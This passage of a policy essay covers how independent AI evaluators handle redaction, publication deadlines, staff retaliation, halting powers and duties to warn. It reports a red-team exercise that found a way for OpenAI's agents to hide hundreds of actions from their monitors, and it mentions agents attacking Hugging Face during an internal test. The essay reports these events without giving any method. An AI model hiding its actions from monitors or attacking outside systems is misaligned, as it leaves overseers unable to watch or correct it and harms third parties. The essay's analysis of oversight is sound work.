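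The same two nonprofits had accepted worse terms from the same company that summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to attack the system that monitors its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public saw only a broad summary, released on 22 October, more than two months after the exercise ended. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it actually used, but the evaluators had not checked this.

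Keeping most of those 61 pages private was probably right, because they contained instructions for evading a safeguard. But disclosing that OpenAI had removed something from the summary wouldn't have helped an agent evade anything. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

An intermediary can also review somebody else's redactions. When Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and discussed what Anthropic had removed for the public version. This is valuable to outsiders, who can't tell a justified redaction from an evasive one. But such a review doesn't always cover evidence that a report leaves out entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence that never appeared in it, such as internal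 tests and a staff survey. METR therefore had no specific redactions to comment on, and it did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. Omissions can hide as much as redactions, and readers can't see where they were made.

Evaluators also restrain themselves. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that some of their drafting, editing and redaction choices reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The people exposed to the risk were therefore reading an account shaped partly by concern about future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their access "comes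 at a cost".

If the law required developers to admit evaluators, a developer couldn't punish a harsh report by ending the visits, so evaluators would have less reason to soften their reports.

### Deadlines and silence

METR proposed in October that developers should allow timely publication. A true report is of little use to people after the danger has reached them. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November, and the company's models and practices could have changed by then.

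A fixed date also makes silence informative. Suppose 10% of assessments find a serious danger, and a company delays 60% of those reports, while 10% of the others are late for innocent reasons. Out of 1,000 assessments, 60 serious reports and 90 harmless ones will be late, so a late report has a 40% chance of containing something serious. Without a date, outsiders can't tell a suppressed report from one that the evaluator is still writing.

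People may read an auditor's silence as reassurance. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early METR statement that it had tried out informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but had no formal arrangements or access commitments. Anyone who assumed then that METR would speak up if a company did something alarming was relying on it to do a job it didn't have.

Giving companies a private report before publishing a public one can also help, because it lets them correct errors and fix flaws. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first prepared a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. But readers can't tell from the public report which facts the companies refused to disclose.

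### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator can't publish what employees are afraid to tell her. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding, "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had been warning the company about losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

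Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied ever doing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang did not describe the same conversation, but she warned that the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

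OpenAI disputes all this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

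Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, because OpenAI has published neither the evidence nor the rule the three allegedly broke. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal. Most employers would have dismissed them if they passed on material they had no right to share, but if they didn't, OpenAI punished people for helping the investigation it had invited. Their former colleagues know only that people who talked to evaluators lost their jobs, so an honest employee who isn't sure what they're allowed to share will probably say less.

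Clearer rules would help both sides. Anthropic tells its staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except about the excluded categories. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list can approach Apollo's team, but the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can suggest names for the list, but that does little to help an employee who is worried about her own manager. METR has asked for private interviews with staff.

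Since January 2026, a California statute has barred large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who wants legal protection is safer reporting to the authorities than to an evaluator her employer has invited in.

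### Who can halt an AI model

No private evaluator can stop an AI company from doing anything. The White House accord of September 2026 didn't change this. The one-page accord is voluntary, and although President Trump called it "morally binding", a company that ignored an evaluator's warning would be breaking a promise, not the law. Independent evaluation is one of the accord's four safety measures, but Reuters notes that the accord did not specify how the reviews should work.

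Government institutes, which rely on companies' goodwill, are in much the same position. If the UK AI Security Institute found that a model was dangerous days before its release, its staff could call the company and the minister, but they couldn't block the release.

California's two new verification laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, cover auditors more fully than halting. Peter can use the state's register to check whether an auditor has met the requirements for listing, but being listed doesn't let the auditor stop anything. The federal licensing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is still a bill, which two representatives introduced in July, according to CNBC.

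States can also go to court. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force the release of documents and may eventually lead a court to order changes, but it tends to come after the harm. Alerting an attorney general is therefore a real but slow way for an intermediary to act on a risk.

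The European Union has the widest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or for access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

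The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a formal warning, called a *qualified alert*, if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel doesn't have to persuade the developer or the public. The same system therefore includes people who can raise an alert and people who can act on it, rather like the monitoring board and the health agencies in the vaccine case.

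These powers mainly cover models on the European market, and it is doubtful how far they reach a model that a company in California uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so even a successful intervention might leave the public with little explanation. A person in Brazil benefits only if the developer fixes the model everywhere.

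A regulator with the power to stop a plant may do so over a false alarm, which would cost Joan her extra $2,000 a year. It may also become reluctant to use the power because the consequences are so large. One answer, suggested by the drug trials, is to agree in advance what evidence would justify stopping. Another is to make halts temporary, so that an inspector could close the plant for a week but would need someone else's approval to extend the closure.

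### A danger the intermediary may not describe

The hardest case for premise 5 is an intermediary that finds a grave danger, can't stop it, and has promised not to reveal what it is. California's supreme court ruled on a smaller version of this problem in 1976. In 1969 a student at the University of California had told a psychologist there that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her. The court wrote that the privilege protecting what patients say "ends where the public peril begins", and held that a therapist who knows that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect the victim.

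Four years later, the same court showed how narrow this protection for exposed people was. A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court decided the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood. It thought a general warning would do little good, since parents couldn't all keep their children indoors indefinitely.

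A risk to a million people is more like the second case. But the court's reasoning should not automatically apply, because it depended on how little parents could do with the warning. If the St. George monitor had been bound to secrecy, a warning to avoid fresh milk would have been easy to give, easy to follow and useful to thousands of families he couldn't name. An intermediary's duty to warn people should depend on whether they can use the warning, even if the intermediary can't identify them.

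Secrecy rules need not prevent an intermediary from warning people at risk. Under a 2015 directive, American intelligence agencies that learn of a credible and specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must generally warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The agencies can do this without revealing how they know. Officials keep some discretion because the directive allows exceptions, including one for warnings that would endanger sources or operations.

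An evaluator who finds a danger she can't describe could still publish something like a gist, telling people what kind of harm to expect and what they can do about it. If even that would help an attacker, she can at least stop reassuring people by withdrawing her earlier favourable verdict and saying that she has done so. The British special advocates who refused new appointments did something similar. Withdrawing the verdict tells the public little, as Senator Wyden's warning about the Patriot Act did, but it stops the risk-imposer from quoting the evaluator in its defence.

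The intermediary also owes it to the exposed people to report the danger to somebody who can act on it. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, but the attack was already public by then. If nobody else knows about a danger, the intermediary needs to report it to somebody who can receive the information in secret, such as a safety regulator or the scientific panel's AI Office. Reporting achieves nothing if the recipient is also the one imposing the risk, as the AEC was.

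When computer security researchers find a flaw in a program, many tell its maker privately and set a date, often 90 days later, when they will publish the flaw whether or not it has been fixed. This pressure works because the maker can usually fix the flaw by then and users can install the repair. Publishing would be reckless if nobody could repair the flaw, as with a method for getting weapon designs out of a model that anyone can download. In that case, the evaluator could set a date for disclosing that the company hadn't solved a serious problem, without revealing the method.

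If all this fails, she may have to consider breaking her promise. The serious objection is that a company that has seen one evaluator break confidentiality may shut out the rest, and people exposed to later risks would then have no one to read the files for them. That is a good reason not to publish every troubling document, but it hardly justifies staying silent when a tank is about to burst and the neighbours still have time to leave.

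Therapists now commonly tell new patients at the first meeting what the limits of confidentiality are. An evaluation contract could likewise list the dangers that the evaluator will report to a named authority without asking the company, and the few that she will announce to the people exposed to them. If a company refused to sign such a clause, she would at least know before starting work that it was unwilling to accept those disclosures.
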